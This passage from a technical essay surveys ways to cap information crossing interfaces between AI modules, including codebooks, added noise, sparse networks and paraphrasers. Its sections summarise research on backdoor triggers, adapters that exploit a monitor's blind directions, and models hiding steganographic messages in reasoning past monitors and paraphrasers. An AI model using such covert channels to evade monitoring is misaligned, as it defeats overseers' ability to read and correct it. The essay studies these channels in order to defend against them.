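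When Tamkin and colleagues froze the 410-million-parameter model and trained only the codebooks, accuracy fell to 31 per cent. A developer therefore cannot insert a narrow codebook into a finished model and expect it to work without training the model as well.

These codebooks do not divide the model into layers that a verifier could check separately. They round what an attention head or MLP adds to the residual stream, the running vector passed from layer to layer, but they do not round the stream itself. Codebooks on the attention heads do limit how much information one token position can receive from the others, because positions exchange information only through attention. The limit is 24 × 16 × 91, or about 35,000 bits per position, which allows far too many possible messages for anyone to test them all.

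One of Tamkin and colleagues' smaller experiments suggests a way to tighten a codebook after training. They trained a four-layer model on number sequences generated by a simple 100-state machine. On 10,240 test sequences, the codebook on the second MLP used only 1,027 of its 10,000 codes. A developer could delete the unused codes, lowering the cap from 13.3 bits to 10.0 without changing any output on those sequences. The sender could then no longer use them to signal a trigger, a rare input that switches a module to behaviour it does not otherwise show. Starting with fewer codes made the models less accurate, so it is better to delete codes after training.

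In the same model, a code that stood for one of the machine's states identified that state with an average precision of 97.1 per cent, compared with 70.5 per cent for the best single neuron. This makes codes easier to interpret than ordinary activations. But the codes acquire their meanings during training, and Tamkin and colleagues also found some with no discernible pattern.

### Discrete messages between modules

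Liu and colleagues wanted better performance on unfamiliar inputs, and their results show that a narrow interface can sometimes improve a network. They tested a small transformer on questions about shapes in a picture. With eight segments per message, accuracy rose from 76 to 88 per cent on questions about relations between two objects, and from 57 to 63 per cent on questions about three objects. With one segment, the gains were smaller and varied much more between runs.

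Liu and colleagues also trained graph networks, in which each node stands for an object and receives messages from the others, to predict movement in eight Atari games. Discrete messages raised the average score in all eight. They count six of the improvements as statistically significant, but only five of their p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05.

A likely reason for the gains is that these messages suit a discrete code. For example, a neighbouring object either blocks a move or does not. Liu and colleagues deliberately chose tasks of this kind and warn that discretization can reduce what a network can express. The experiments therefore do not show that a capacity-limited interface could connect two large language models without reducing performance.

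Liu and colleagues also prove a sampling result that depends on G ln L, the bound on bits in natural-log units. If a verifier scores a system between 0 and 1 on 10,000 random examples, then with eight segments and 256 codes the theorem guarantees with 99 per cent confidence that each message's measured contribution to the average score is within 0.05 of its true contribution. For a continuous vector of 4,096 entries, the matching theorem allows an error above 1.4, which is larger than the score's whole range. The guarantee for discrete messages covers only averages. A message that appears once in a thousand cases contributes at most 0.001 to the average, so its measured contribution can be within 0.05 of the true value even if the message causes a crash every time.

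### What the count has to include

The bound holds only if M covers every difference in the sender's behaviour that the receiver can detect, including whether and when it sends a message as well as the symbols in it. Suppose the cart's sender can transmit its 8-bit distance once each second, at any of 100 moments the receiver can tell apart, or stay silent. There are then 256 × 100 + 1 possibilities per second, which is 14.6 bits instead of 8.

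The order of a message's parts can carry more information than the parts do. If a sender returns ten yes-or-no answers, each labelled with its question, the answers carry at most 10 bits. If it can also choose the order in which to list them, that choice can carry another log₂ 10! ≈ 21.8 bits. Tamkin and colleagues avoid this by adding the codes together, which discards their order. If their interface sent eight codes as an ordered list instead, its capacity would be about 106 bits rather than 91.

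Variable length also adds capacity. A text that can end in 0 to 255 blank spaces has 8 extra bits of capacity, although it looks the same to a human reader. *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization* (2022) extends the method of Liu and colleagues by letting the bottleneck's tightness vary. If a sender can choose among four settings, the verifier must add up the number of possible messages under each. The choice adds at most 2 bits to the capacity of the widest setting, but the safety argument must be based on that setting even if the sender rarely needs it.

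A sender also conveys information by choosing which module to call. If it can call any one of 16 modules, the choice conveys up to 4 bits, even if the call is empty. In a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to 8 of 128 experts, the choice of experts can convey up to about 40 bits per token at each such layer.

A designer can remove most of this extra capacity with ordinary code that pads every message to the same length, sorts its parts, releases it at fixed times and sends it to the same receiver. Paths around the interface are harder to deal with because a count of the codes does not include them, so the verifier has to trace every connection between the modules before counting. The residual stream was one such path in the codebook models. In the transformer of Liu and colleagues, the codebook covered attention only in the last two layers, so token positions could exchange unrounded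 vectors in any earlier layer.

### A fixed projector after the model

A model's output can be capped without changing the model. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) does this for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that a language model uses to carry out a task. Each skill has a manifest listing its permitted capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network. The model acts by writing a tool call, which contains an operation, its arguments and some reasoning. Metere makes no assumptions about the model's intentions and treats it as an adversary that can write any call.

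Between the model and the tools, Metere places a deterministic function called a projector. If y is the model's call and D the set of permitted capabilities, the projector is

π(y) = cap(y) if cap(y) is in D, and ⊥ otherwise,

where cap(y) is the capability that the call requires and ⊥ means that the system refuses it. There are only |D| + 1 possible outputs, so each carries at most log₂(|D| + 1) bits. By the data-processing inequality, nothing the model writes can raise this limit. With ten permitted capabilities, it is 3.5 bits per call. A sequence of eight calls then has 11⁸, or about 214 million, possible outcomes, which Metere considers few enough to check one by one.

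This bound covers only the capability label, but a working tool also needs arguments. A permitted call to read a file contains a file name, and a 20-character name drawn from 64 possible characters can carry 120 bits. If the system checks the label and then forwards the original call, those bits go through as well. The 3.5-bit figure is correct for a record of which capabilities the model requested, but much too low for what the model can send to the tools.

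The same idea can bound the whole call if the projector builds a new call instead of forwarding the original. Suppose each of the ten capabilities has 100 approved sets of arguments. The projector could pick the approved call that matches the model's request and discard everything else the model wrote. It would then have 1,001 possible outputs, including refusal, so each output could carry at most 10 bits. However, the model could no longer open a file that nobody had approved in advance.

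### Making a channel absent

Some undeclared channels are too similar to normal behaviour for a detector to find. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) studies one in adapters, which are small updates that a third party sells or shares for a public language model. A safety monitor measures the model's activations along certain directions. The monitor is a matrix M, and it cannot detect any change δ in the activations for which Mδ = 0. An adapter that responds to such changes can receive a signal that the monitor cannot detect, however strong the signal is.

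In GPT-2, a monitor of a single attention head covers 128 of the 768 dimensions and is blind to the other 640. Looking for adapters that use these blind directions does not identify the backdoored ones, because honest adapters use them too. Dahlem and Vieira found that honest and backdoored adapters overlapped on every statistic of blind-direction use they tried.

They therefore propose to build adapters that cannot read those directions. An adapter of this type is a product of two matrices, BA, where A reads the activations and B writes the result. The publisher constructs A as CM for some matrix C, so every input passes through the monitor's matrix M first. If Mδ = 0, then BAδ = BCMδ = 0, and the adapter does not react to δ. For example, a monitor that sees only the first of two numbers has M = (1, 0). The construction then allows A = (0.5, 0) but rules out A = (0.5, 2), which could read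 the second number as well.

The publisher then supplies a cryptographic proof that A = CM without revealing A or C. The proofs took 6 to 48 seconds to produce and less than half a second to check. The equation holds exactly in fixed-point arithmetic, which matters because a later layer could amplify a tiny remaining signal. On a model with half a billion parameters, adapters built this way kept 98 to 99 per cent of their usefulness on two instruction tasks.

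The certificate does not cap the number of bits. An adapter may still respond in any way to the dimensions visible to the monitor, and 128 such dimensions at 16 bits each could carry 2,048 bits. The public model under the adapter also keeps any response it already had to the blind directions, and the proof cannot establish that the monitor covers the right things. For modular verification, the construction is most useful alongside a discrete interface, because it can show that a particular path around the interface does not exist, which would otherwise have to be assumed when counting messages.

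### Sparse networks and their cost

Weight-sparse transformers remove connections throughout a network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A zero weight guarantees that one unit does not directly affect another. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes this guarantee as the method's main advantage but says training this way has a "terrible cost".

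Gao and colleagues looked for circuits, the smallest parts of a model that could perform a simple task such as closing a string with the right quotation mark. At equal performance, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models. But sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability.

Better software could reduce some of this extra computation, but some of it is due to hardware. Graphics processors do most of their arithmetic in units built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, those units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. A sparse network's weights are scattered among zeros and don't form solid blocks, so Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse networks will ever be as efficient as dense ones.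 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still lists the extra computation as a drawback and reports that interpretability is hard to preserve beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

The circuits are also not modules in the sense verification requires. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit had 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit used nine of them. The other 32 could carry influence in or out on other inputs. Gao and colleagues isolated each circuit by freezing everything outside it at average values, which they accept is an imperfect test of how the full model works. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates their main results and presents evidence that the circuits do not match the model's real computations. Single weights may be easier to explain. *Individual Parameters in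 Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of the nonzero weights have an understandable role, far more than in a dense model.

Removing connections does not limit what the remaining ones carry. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, one number took three meaningful values, which showed whether the current position was outside a list, in a simple list or in a nested list. Gao and colleagues tried to restrict every unit in their circuits to two values, which often worked but made some features lose information. A verifier who wants a small bound therefore still needs to round the values in a sparse network.

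Sparsity is much easier to impose on activations than on weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer models on children's stories and allowed only a few MLP neurons per layer to be active for each token, 8 of 8,192 in their main model. The choice of neurons carries about 89 bits. The strength of each active neuron is a positive number, and at 16-bit precision the eight strengths could carry nearly 120 bits more. The total is about 209 bits, compared with 4,096 for an unrestricted output of 256 numbers. Rounding the strengths, which account for more than half of the total, could reduce it further.

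The restricted model needed an MLP roughly eight times as wide as a dense model's to achieve the same loss. From 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues estimate that going from 64 active neurons to 8 requires about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss constant. These figures are encouraging, but they come from very small models and simple text. As in the codebook models, the residual stream also carries unrounded information past every MLP.

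A designer who wants to verify two modules separately can leave both dense if the link between them is narrow. The penalty that Gao and colleagues report comes from making a whole network easier to read, not from adding one discrete interface. The codebook results may also overstate the penalty for a single interface, because Tamkin and colleagues put restrictions in all 24 layers.

### Text or hidden states

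In most systems that combine several language models, the models exchange text, but one model can also pass another its hidden states (the vectors inside the network) or its cache. The cache holds the key and value vectors that a transformer saves for each token at every layer to avoid recomputing them. If a model has 32 layers and saves 1,024 numbers as keys and 1,024 as values in each layer, at 16 bits per number, its cache takes up about one million bits per token, compared with at most 17 bits for the token itself.

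A wide link can improve performance because the sender does not have to put everything it has computed into words. For example, it can pass on several possible readings of a document, where a short summary would keep only one. The receiver also saves the time it would need to read and process the text. But every one of those million bits could be used to leak information, and nobody can check a cache's contents by reading it. People can inspect a text message, but it isn't narrow either, since 500 tokens can carry about 8,300 bits.

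A system can sometimes have the speed of a cache without the extra capacity. If the cache is a fixed function of a text the receiver may see anyway, there are no more possible caches than possible texts. Trusted code could compute the cache from the text with frozen weights and pass it to the receiver. The bound on the text would then apply to the cache too, however many numbers the cache contains. The bound no longer holds if the sender supplies the cache, because the receiver cannot tell whether the vectors depend only on the agreed text or also on something the sender saw in private. A verifier would have to recompute the cache to check this, which would take the time the cache was meant to save.

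## Added noise

Adding random numbers to the vector a module sends limits how much information gets through, because similar vectors become hard to tell apart. The sender can still transmit any vector, whereas a codebook restricts the sender to a shorter list. A designer can therefore keep a wide interface, such as a layer's output of 256 numbers, and still cap how much information crosses it.

### The Gaussian channel

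Suppose the sender transmits a number x, and code outside the network adds a random number n from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero. The receiver reads x + n. The signal power P is the mean of x², and the noise power N is the mean of n². The capacity of this channel is

C = ½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits per number.

The received number has a typical size of √(P + N), and the noise blurs it by about √N, so the receiver can distinguish roughly √(P + N)/√N levels. C is the logarithm of that ratio. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) gives Shannon's formula for a continuous signal of bandwidth W, which is W log₂(1 + P/N) bits per second. Such a signal supplies 2W independent numbers per second, so dividing by 2W gives ½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits per number.

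If the noise in each dimension is independent, the vector's capacity is the sum of the dimensions' capacities. With 256 dimensions and P/N = 1, each dimension carries at most half a bit and the whole vector at most 128 bits. With P/N = 0.01, the whole vector carries at most about 1.8 bits. Without noise, the same vector at 16-bit precision could carry 4,096 bits.

If the designer caps the vector's total power, a longer vector helps the sender very little. Spreading the same total power over a million dimensions instead of 256 would raise the limit only from 1.84 to 1.85 bits.

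### Conditions for the bound

The size of the sender's outputs must be limited relative to the noise, because training can reward larger outputs for getting more information through. *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation* (Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues, 2023) compares five ways of training agents to send binary messages. In a task with one-byte messages, the average size of the senders' raw outputs stayed below 0.5 under the one method without noise, approached 1.8 under two of the noisy methods, and exceeded 2.0 under the other two.

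At the 256-number interface, a sender that made its outputs ten times larger would raise the power P a hundredfold and the capacity from 1.8 to 128 bits. Code outside the network therefore has to rescale every vector to a fixed length or clip every entry to a fixed range. A normalization layer with a trainable scale does not limit P unless the designer freezes the scale. Low average power on test data is not enough either, because a rare message could be far larger.

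The noise must also be unpredictable and newly drawn for each message. If the code adds the same noise vector every time, the receiver can learn that vector during training and subtract it. If the sender can read the random-number generator's seed, it can compensate for the noise in advance. A verifier also has to count every copy of a message, because a receiver that gets twelve copies, each with new noise, can average them and cut the noise power by a factor of twelve. At P/N = 0.01, this raises the limit from 1.8 to 21 bits.

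Computer arithmetic can also let information through without noise. If the noise generator produces only multiples of 0.001 and the sender's number has six decimal places, the last three places cross the interface unchanged. Rounding the sum to three decimal places removes them.

Finally, the noise has to be present at run time. Noise during training affects what the networks learn, but it does not limit the capacity of a channel that later runs without noise.

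Even when all these conditions hold, noise does not make the receiver easier to check. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the receiver can get any vector, and a verifier cannot test every possible message. Any guarantee about the receiver must therefore be probabilistic.

### The variational information bottleneck

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, let the network choose its own noise and penalize it for the information it sends. For an input x, the sender outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each entry of the message, and the system draws the message z from that normal distribution. Training minimizes the average of

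−log q(y|z) + β KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z)).

The first term is the receiver's error in predicting the correct answer y. The second is a penalty with weight β. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the sender's distribution for this input, p(z|x), is from a fixed reference distribution r(z), here a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one entry, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) in natural-log units. A sender that ignores the input can reduce the divergence to zero. Outputting μ = 3 with σ = 1 gives a divergence of 4.5 units, or 6.5 bits.

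This penalty is an upper bound on the average information in the message. The mutual information I(Z;X) is the average divergence of p(z|x) from p(z), the distribution of messages over all inputs. Since p(z) is hard to compute, Alemi and colleagues use r(z) instead:

I(Z;X) = E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))] − KL(p(z) ‖ r(z)) ≤ E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))].

The inequality holds because a KL divergence is never negative.

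Noise can improve accuracy on a task that needs little information. A model with a noisy 256-number bottleneck misclassified 1.13 per cent of images of handwritten digits, compared with 1.38 per cent for an ordinary network. The best results came when the bound on the information was between about 10 and 100 bits. Errors rose sharply when the information fell below log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, the amount needed to name one of ten digits.

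Alemi and colleagues average the penalty over training examples, so it does not limit any single message, and neither does the penalty proposed for concept bottleneck models. An image that appears once in 10,000 cases and has a penalty of 1,000 bits adds only 0.1 bits to the average, and a trigger that never appears in the training data adds nothing. The sender also controls σ. As β approached zero, training made σ shrink almost to zero, and a network trained with a larger β could still output a tiny σ for a rare input. A designer could train with the penalty and then use ordinary code to fix σ and clip μ, which would restore the Gaussian bound for every message.

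### Noise during training only

In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Foerster, Assael and colleagues trained cooperating agents to develop their own messages. During training, a unit between the agents adds normally distributed noise to the sender's number m and passes the sum through the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At run time, the unit adds no noise and sends 1 if m is positive and 0 otherwise.

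The logistic curve is steep around zero and nearly flat at both ends. With a noise standard deviation of 2, an output of 0 typically reaches the receiver as a value between 0.12 and 0.88, while an output of 10 typically arrives as more than 0.999. A sender can therefore communicate reliably by using extreme values, which makes its messages almost binary. When agents played prisoners who could communicate only through a light switch, their outputs clustered around the centre without noise but split into two groups when noise was added.

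Foerster and colleagues estimate that with a standard deviation above 2, the receiver can reliably distinguish only two values, so the channel effectively transmits one bit. This is not a strict bound because the logistic function is reversible and nothing limits m, so a receiver able to tell 10⁻⁶ from 10⁻³⁰ could recognize more than two values. At run time, the threshold limits the channel to one bit. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) describes a similar design that adds noise in training and sends only the highest-scoring symbol in tests. In both designs, the run-time bound is log₂ M bits for M possible symbols.

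One experiment by Foerster and colleagues shows a sender using spare capacity. Agents had to tell each other which of ten digits they had seen, sending one bit at a time. With weak training noise (a standard deviation of 0.5) and a single message, their score fell to about 70 per cent of its training level after the switch to binary messages, probably because they had learned to pack more than one bit into the noisy training channel. With four messages, enough to identify a digit, the score did not drop.

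Adding noise during training can also slow learning and lower scores, though the effect varies by task. When five agents had to compare numbers from 0 to 255, Vanneste and colleagues' noiseless method came close to the maximum score after 5,000 training iterations, while the noisy methods needed more than 60,000 to reach their best results and still scored lower. But in a navigation task where one agent directed another to a landmark, the noiseless method performed worst.

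### Error correction

Noise affects declared content and leakage alike, and a sender can protect either with an error-correcting code. If noise has a 10 per cent chance of flipping each bit, sending every bit three times and taking a majority vote reduces the error rate to 2.8 per cent. Much better codes exist. Shannon proved that at any transmission rate below capacity, a long enough code can make the error probability as small as desired.

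Noise therefore slows leakage without stopping it. To send a random 128-bit key reliably, the warehouse cart's sender would need 16 one-byte messages without noise and roughly 30 if noise flips each bit with probability 0.1. Sending the key through the 256-number interface with P/N = 0.01 would take about 70 messages. In practice it could take more, because short codes transmit below capacity.

Trained agents can find such codes without being taught them. Vanneste and colleagues gave each of ten agents a 0 or a 1 and had them use one another's three-bit messages to judge whether all had received the same number. Half the time, the environment flipped one randomly chosen bit of a message. Agents trained with noise scored between 9.84 and 9.91 out of 10, while those trained without it scored 5.14, about the same as guessing. The successful agents had learned to use messages that could still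 be told apart after a flip, such as 000 and 111.

This channel's capacity is 3 − 1.79 = 1.21 bits per message, so the agents used most of it to send their one bit. Vanneste and colleagues suggest that training noise helped the agents explore possible codes. If so, training with noise could also make a hidden code more resistant to noise at run time.

### Average and worst-case leakage

Capacity describes reliable communication over many uses, so it can be a poor guide to a single short message. Moskowitz and Kang give the example of a channel that transmits 100 bits perfectly and then only noise. Its capacity is zero, but it can leak most of a 128-bit key. They recommend also considering how long a harmful message would have to be and how accurately it would arrive.

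Average mutual information can be misleading too. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* compares two programs that handle a random secret. For a 128-bit key, the first program reveals the whole key if its last three bits are zero and otherwise outputs 1. The second always reveals the last 17 bits. An observer of the first program can guess the whole key about one time in eight, compared with a chance of only 2⁻¹¹¹ for the second. Yet the first appears safer because its mutual information is lower, at 16.2 bits compared with 17.

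Min-capacity captures this difference. Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016), in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, define it through an observer who gets one guess at the secret. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing the output can multiply the chance of guessing correctly, whatever the secret's starting probabilities. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, gives a simple formula for it:

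C_min = log₂ Σ_y max_x p(y|x).

For each output y, the formula takes the highest probability that any input x gives it, and then adds these up.

École Polytechnique's lecture slides *Quantitative approaches to information protection* (2014) include a channel with two inputs and two outputs in which each input leads to its matching output with probability 2/3. Its Shannon capacity is 0.08 bits. The highest probabilities for the two outputs add up to 4/3, so its min-capacity is log₂(4/3), or 0.42 bits, about five times as much. If a fair coin flip is sent through the channel, seeing the output raises an observer's chance of guessing the flip from 1/2 to 2/3.

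Without noise, the highest probability for each possible output is 1, so the min-capacity is the logarithm of the number of outputs. According to slides from École Polytechnique, Shannon capacity has the same value in this case. A verifier of a quantized interface therefore doesn't have to choose between the two measures, but noise can make their values very different.

| Channel | Capacity (bits) | Min-capacity (bits) |
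|---|---|---|
| The cart's byte, no noise | 8 | 8 |
| The cart's byte, each bit flipped with probability 0.1 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| 256 clipped numbers, P/N = 1 | at most 128 | 217 |
| 256 clipped numbers, P/N = 0.01 | at most 1.8 | 28 |
| A 128-bit message that arrives 1 per cent of the time and is otherwise blank | 1.3 | 121 |

For the clipped numbers, P is the largest permitted value of x², and the sum in the formula becomes an integral. Each number then has a min-capacity of log₂(1 + √(2P/πN)). When the noise is strong, capacity falls in proportion to P/N, but min-capacity falls only in proportion to √(P/N). Reducing the 28 bits to about 3 would require increasing the noise power another hundredfold.

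The right measure depends on the claim in the safety case. Capacity is suitable for estimating how long a sender would need to transmit a large file reliably. Min-capacity is better if one successful message could cause harm, because it includes the rare occasions when the noise fails to hide the message. However, it can overstate the risk. For example, increasing a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of guessing a key by a factor of 2²⁸ gives a chance of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is still negligible.

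*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) studies maximal leakage, a closely related worst-case measure. Maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information and adds up over independent channels. It is hard to estimate from samples because the number needed grows without bound as the rarest input becomes rarer. A designer who controls the noise can calculate the leakage limit instead.

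Issa and colleagues also find that schemes that add independent noise to each input generally do worse on this measure than quantization schemes. Flipping each bit of the cart's byte with probability 0.1 lowers its min-capacity from 8 bits to 6.8 but corrupts 57 per cent of messages. Sending a 6-bit distance in coarser steps would lower the min-capacity to 6 bits without random errors.

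## Paraphrasing text between modules

Much of a text message's capacity lies in choices that do not affect its meaning, such as which of two synonyms to use. A designer can remove many of these choices by having another model paraphrase the message before the receiver reads it.

### How the interface works

The design uses three language models. The writer (the sender) produces a text, the paraphraser rewords it while keeping its meaning, and the reader (the receiver) gets only the reworded version. The designer does not have to trust the writer or the reader, but does have to trust the paraphraser, because a dishonest one could pass on hidden messages or add its own.

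Let X be all the information available to the sender, M the meaning of its text and Z the rewrite. A perfect paraphraser would choose Z using M alone, so two texts with the same meaning would be equally likely to produce any given rewrite. The data-processing inequality then gives I(X;Z) ≤ H(M). Suppose the warehouse cart's sender could write either "the aisle is clear for 12 metres" or "nothing is in the way for 12 metres". The choice between them could carry one bit, which a perfect paraphraser would erase while preserving the distance.

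A paraphraser can erase the information carried by wording by giving every text with the same meaning the same form, much as a codebook maps nearby vectors to one entry. It can also choose a form at random, which works like added noise. Changing the words is not enough. If the paraphraser always swapped "clear" and "empty", a reader trained on its rewrites could still learn the code.

Real paraphrasers lack the guarantee that a codebook provides, because ordinary code can check whether a message is on a list but not whether a rewrite depends only on the original's meaning. The rewrite is also free text, with about 2³³²² possible values at 200 tokens, so a verifier cannot test the reader on all of them.

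### Shoggoth, Face and paraphraser

In *Why Don't We Just… Shoggoth+Face+Paraphraser?*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Abram Demski propose an AI system built on this interface. One model, the "Shoggoth", does the reasoning. Another, the "Face", reads the reasoning and writes the answer that the user sees. Training rewards only the Face for looking good, so the Shoggoth has no incentive to disguise its reasoning, and any bad intentions should appear there in plain words. The paraphraser sits between the two models and makes it harder for the Shoggoth to pass coded messages to the Face.

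Some evidence suggests that training pressure on a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning harder to monitor. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists such direct pressure as a possible cause of encoded reasoning, in which the text carries information that a monitor cannot understand. McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Learn and Generalize Steganographic Chain-of-Thought Under Process Supervision*, penalized a model for using certain strings in its reasoning. The model replaced them with others and kept solving the task by the same method. It also replaced strings of the same kind that had never been penalized in training.

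A paraphraser cannot add what the reasoning leaves out, such as a plan's dangerous side effect that the Shoggoth never mentions. Readable reasoning also helps only if somebody acts on it. In a comment, Demski said with very low confidence that he saw little benefit in exempting reasoning from safety training, because large developers have a financial incentive to do little about worrying results.

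### The figure of 3 bits per kilobyte

*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) estimated how much hidden information survives paraphrasing. For each question, a writer produced an answer that hid a random string of bits. GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the string. GPT-4 also judged the original and paraphrased answers against a reference answer to check whether paraphrasing made them worse.

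The questions were 256 items from AlpacaEval, a varied set of instructions, and 254 from AQUA-RAT, a set of mathematics problems. Roger and Greenblatt built the encoders and decoders themselves, as programs that could call language models, rather than training a model to hide information. Most of the writers used GPT-4. One version of the paraphraser saw only the answer, while another also saw the question and kept only what was relevant to it.

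To estimate capacity, Roger and Greenblatt counted how often the decoder recovered the whole string. If this happens with frequency f for strings of n bits, and every failure scrambles the string completely, the number of bits per answer is

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)).

For example, with 30-bit strings and f = 0.08, C is 2.0 bits. The formula counts partly recovered strings as lost, so it can underestimate the capacity, but Roger and Greenblatt reached similar conclusions when they calculated it in two other ways.

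After paraphrasing, the estimate was almost always below 2 bits per answer. Answers averaged between about 750 and 1,300 characters, which gives the main result of at most 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the schemes that damaged the answers most transmitted more than 1 bit. A Llama 2 model's answers to the AlpacaEval questions had an average entropy of 783 bits, so the information that survived paraphrasing used very little of the available capacity.

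Paraphrasing reduced the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on AlpacaEval by 8 per cent. On AQUA-RAT, the loss was very small compared with the difference between the two models, but the judge rated only the apparent quality of the reasoning, not whether the final answer was right. GPT-3.5's paraphrases of GPT-4's solutions also beat solutions that GPT-3.5 wrote itself with GPT-4's final answer as a hint. The weaker model was therefore passing on ideas it could not have produced itself, which makes the design attractive. Roger and Greenblatt estimated that paraphrasing added 5 per cent to the cost and 50 per cent to the latency at October 2023 prices and speeds.

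### Why the figure is not a capacity

Testing particular codes gives only a lower bound on a channel's capacity, because an untested code may do better. The figure of 3 bits per kilobyte describes the schemes that Roger and Greenblatt tried, with one paraphraser, on two sets of questions.

They argue that their estimate may be too high for the models of the time, because their programs could use hash functions and settings agreed in advance, and too low for advanced models, which could discover codes that no human would think of. They left out attacks on the paraphraser itself, such as a text that persuades it to copy a passage unchanged, reasoning that a developer could train the paraphraser against them after freezing the writer, but they did not do this training.

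Even for the tested schemes, an average of 2 bits is compatible with a large worst case. Under the formula's assumptions, a 30-bit string that arrives intact 8 per cent of the time conveys an average of 2 bits, but the channel's min-capacity is about 26 bits. Seeing the rewrite raises an observer's chance of guessing the string from one in a billion to 8 per cent.

A writer can also convey information through the choice of what to say, and a better paraphraser would not remove this problem. If a text illustrates three points with one example each, and the writer has 16 equally suitable examples for each point, the choice of examples can carry 12 bits. A paraphraser that preserves meaning has to keep the examples, so all 12 bits reach the reader. H(M) in the bound above includes these choices along with the declared content.

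In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) found that information encoded in the pattern of a model's reasoning survives ordinary paraphrasing better than information in its wording. They also found that a paraphraser can remove much of the information in the pattern if it is told which pattern to look for.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) compares codes in formatting, wording and meaning. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to write summaries of loan applications that secretly indicated which of two nationalities each applicant had. In this artificial dataset, nationality fully determined whether the bank approved the loan, while the financial details predicted the decision only about 70 per cent of the time. A decoder that knew the code got every decision right from the original summaries.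 The researchers then had a model paraphrase 1,000 summaries for each of six codes, using either a mild prompt based on Roger's work or an aggressive one meant to disrupt any hidden code. The table gives the decoder's accuracy on the paraphrases for the two codes of each type.

| Location of the code | Mild paraphrase (per cent) | Aggressive paraphrase (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100 and 96 | 61 and 74 |
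| Wording | 84 and 50 | 38 and 52 |
| Meaning | 100 and 100 | 95 and 100 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. A score of 38 per cent offers less protection than 50 per cent, because a reader that reversed every verdict would be right 62 per cent of the time. The two codes based on meaning survived almost intact, even though the aggressive paraphraser replaced most of the word pairs in the text.

Anwar and colleagues planted these codes by training on explicit examples, and they expect codes that emerge on their own to be noisier and easier to disrupt. A loan summary also leaves much more freedom about what to mention than a mathematical proof does. So the experiment is good evidence that paraphrasing can fail completely, but it does not show how often it would fail.

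### The dilemma of the weak paraphraser

In Roger and Greenblatt's design, the paraphraser is trustworthy because it is too weak to read or preserve a hidden code. But it may also be too weak to rewrite the writer's text. Roger and Greenblatt describe two ways this can happen.

The paraphraser may understand a text but be unable to write a good alternative. It may flag an unusual example as a possible signal, but be unable to produce another that explains the point as well. Or it may not understand the text well enough to identify which changes are safe. In a computer program, the order of two function calls can carry a bit. The paraphraser should randomize the order if it doesn't matter, but swapping the calls when it does matter breaks the program. If the paraphraser can't tell whether the order matters, it has to risk either leaving the bit in place or damaging the code.

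In the loan experiment, aggressive paraphrasing sometimes changed the content. Anwar and colleagues had a model compare the paraphrases with the originals, and it found the content intact in 97 per cent of the mild paraphrases but only 84 per cent of the aggressive ones. One rewrite turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenditures of the same amount, and another turned 12 years into "a decade and a half". On ordinary summaries with no code in them, aggressive paraphrasing lowered a separate model's accuracy from 67 to 59 per cent for applications that should be rejected and raised it from 71 to 74 per cent for those that should be accepted. Vague wording had removed some signs of financial trouble.

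The paraphraser can change what a system does even when the writer is honest, so a verifier has to treat it as another module with its own contract. For the cart, that contract would have to rule out overstating the distance. A paraphraser that turned "11.4 metres" into "about 12 metres" would break the guarantee that verification of the receiver depends on, even if it removed every hidden code.

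A stronger paraphraser would make fewer such errors but would be harder to trust, because it might recognize a code and preserve it. Roger and Greenblatt used GPT-3.5 to represent a weak, safe model and GPT-4 to represent a strong, risky one. They warn that paraphrasing may reduce performance too much if the best model in use is far more capable than the best model that cannot hide information.

They suggest narrowing the writer's task so that the paraphraser needs to understand less. An evaluator could penalize the writer for unusual examples where a standard one exists, and coding rules could fix the order of function calls wherever it is optional. With more such rules, the text becomes more like a form with a few permitted entries, and ordinary code can do more of the paraphrasing. They took the same approach in testing a filter for suspicious-looking answers. The filter could rule out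 a blatant high-capacity scheme, but a modified version of the scheme avoided it and still got about 2 bits per answer past the paraphraser.

### Whether models hide content unprompted

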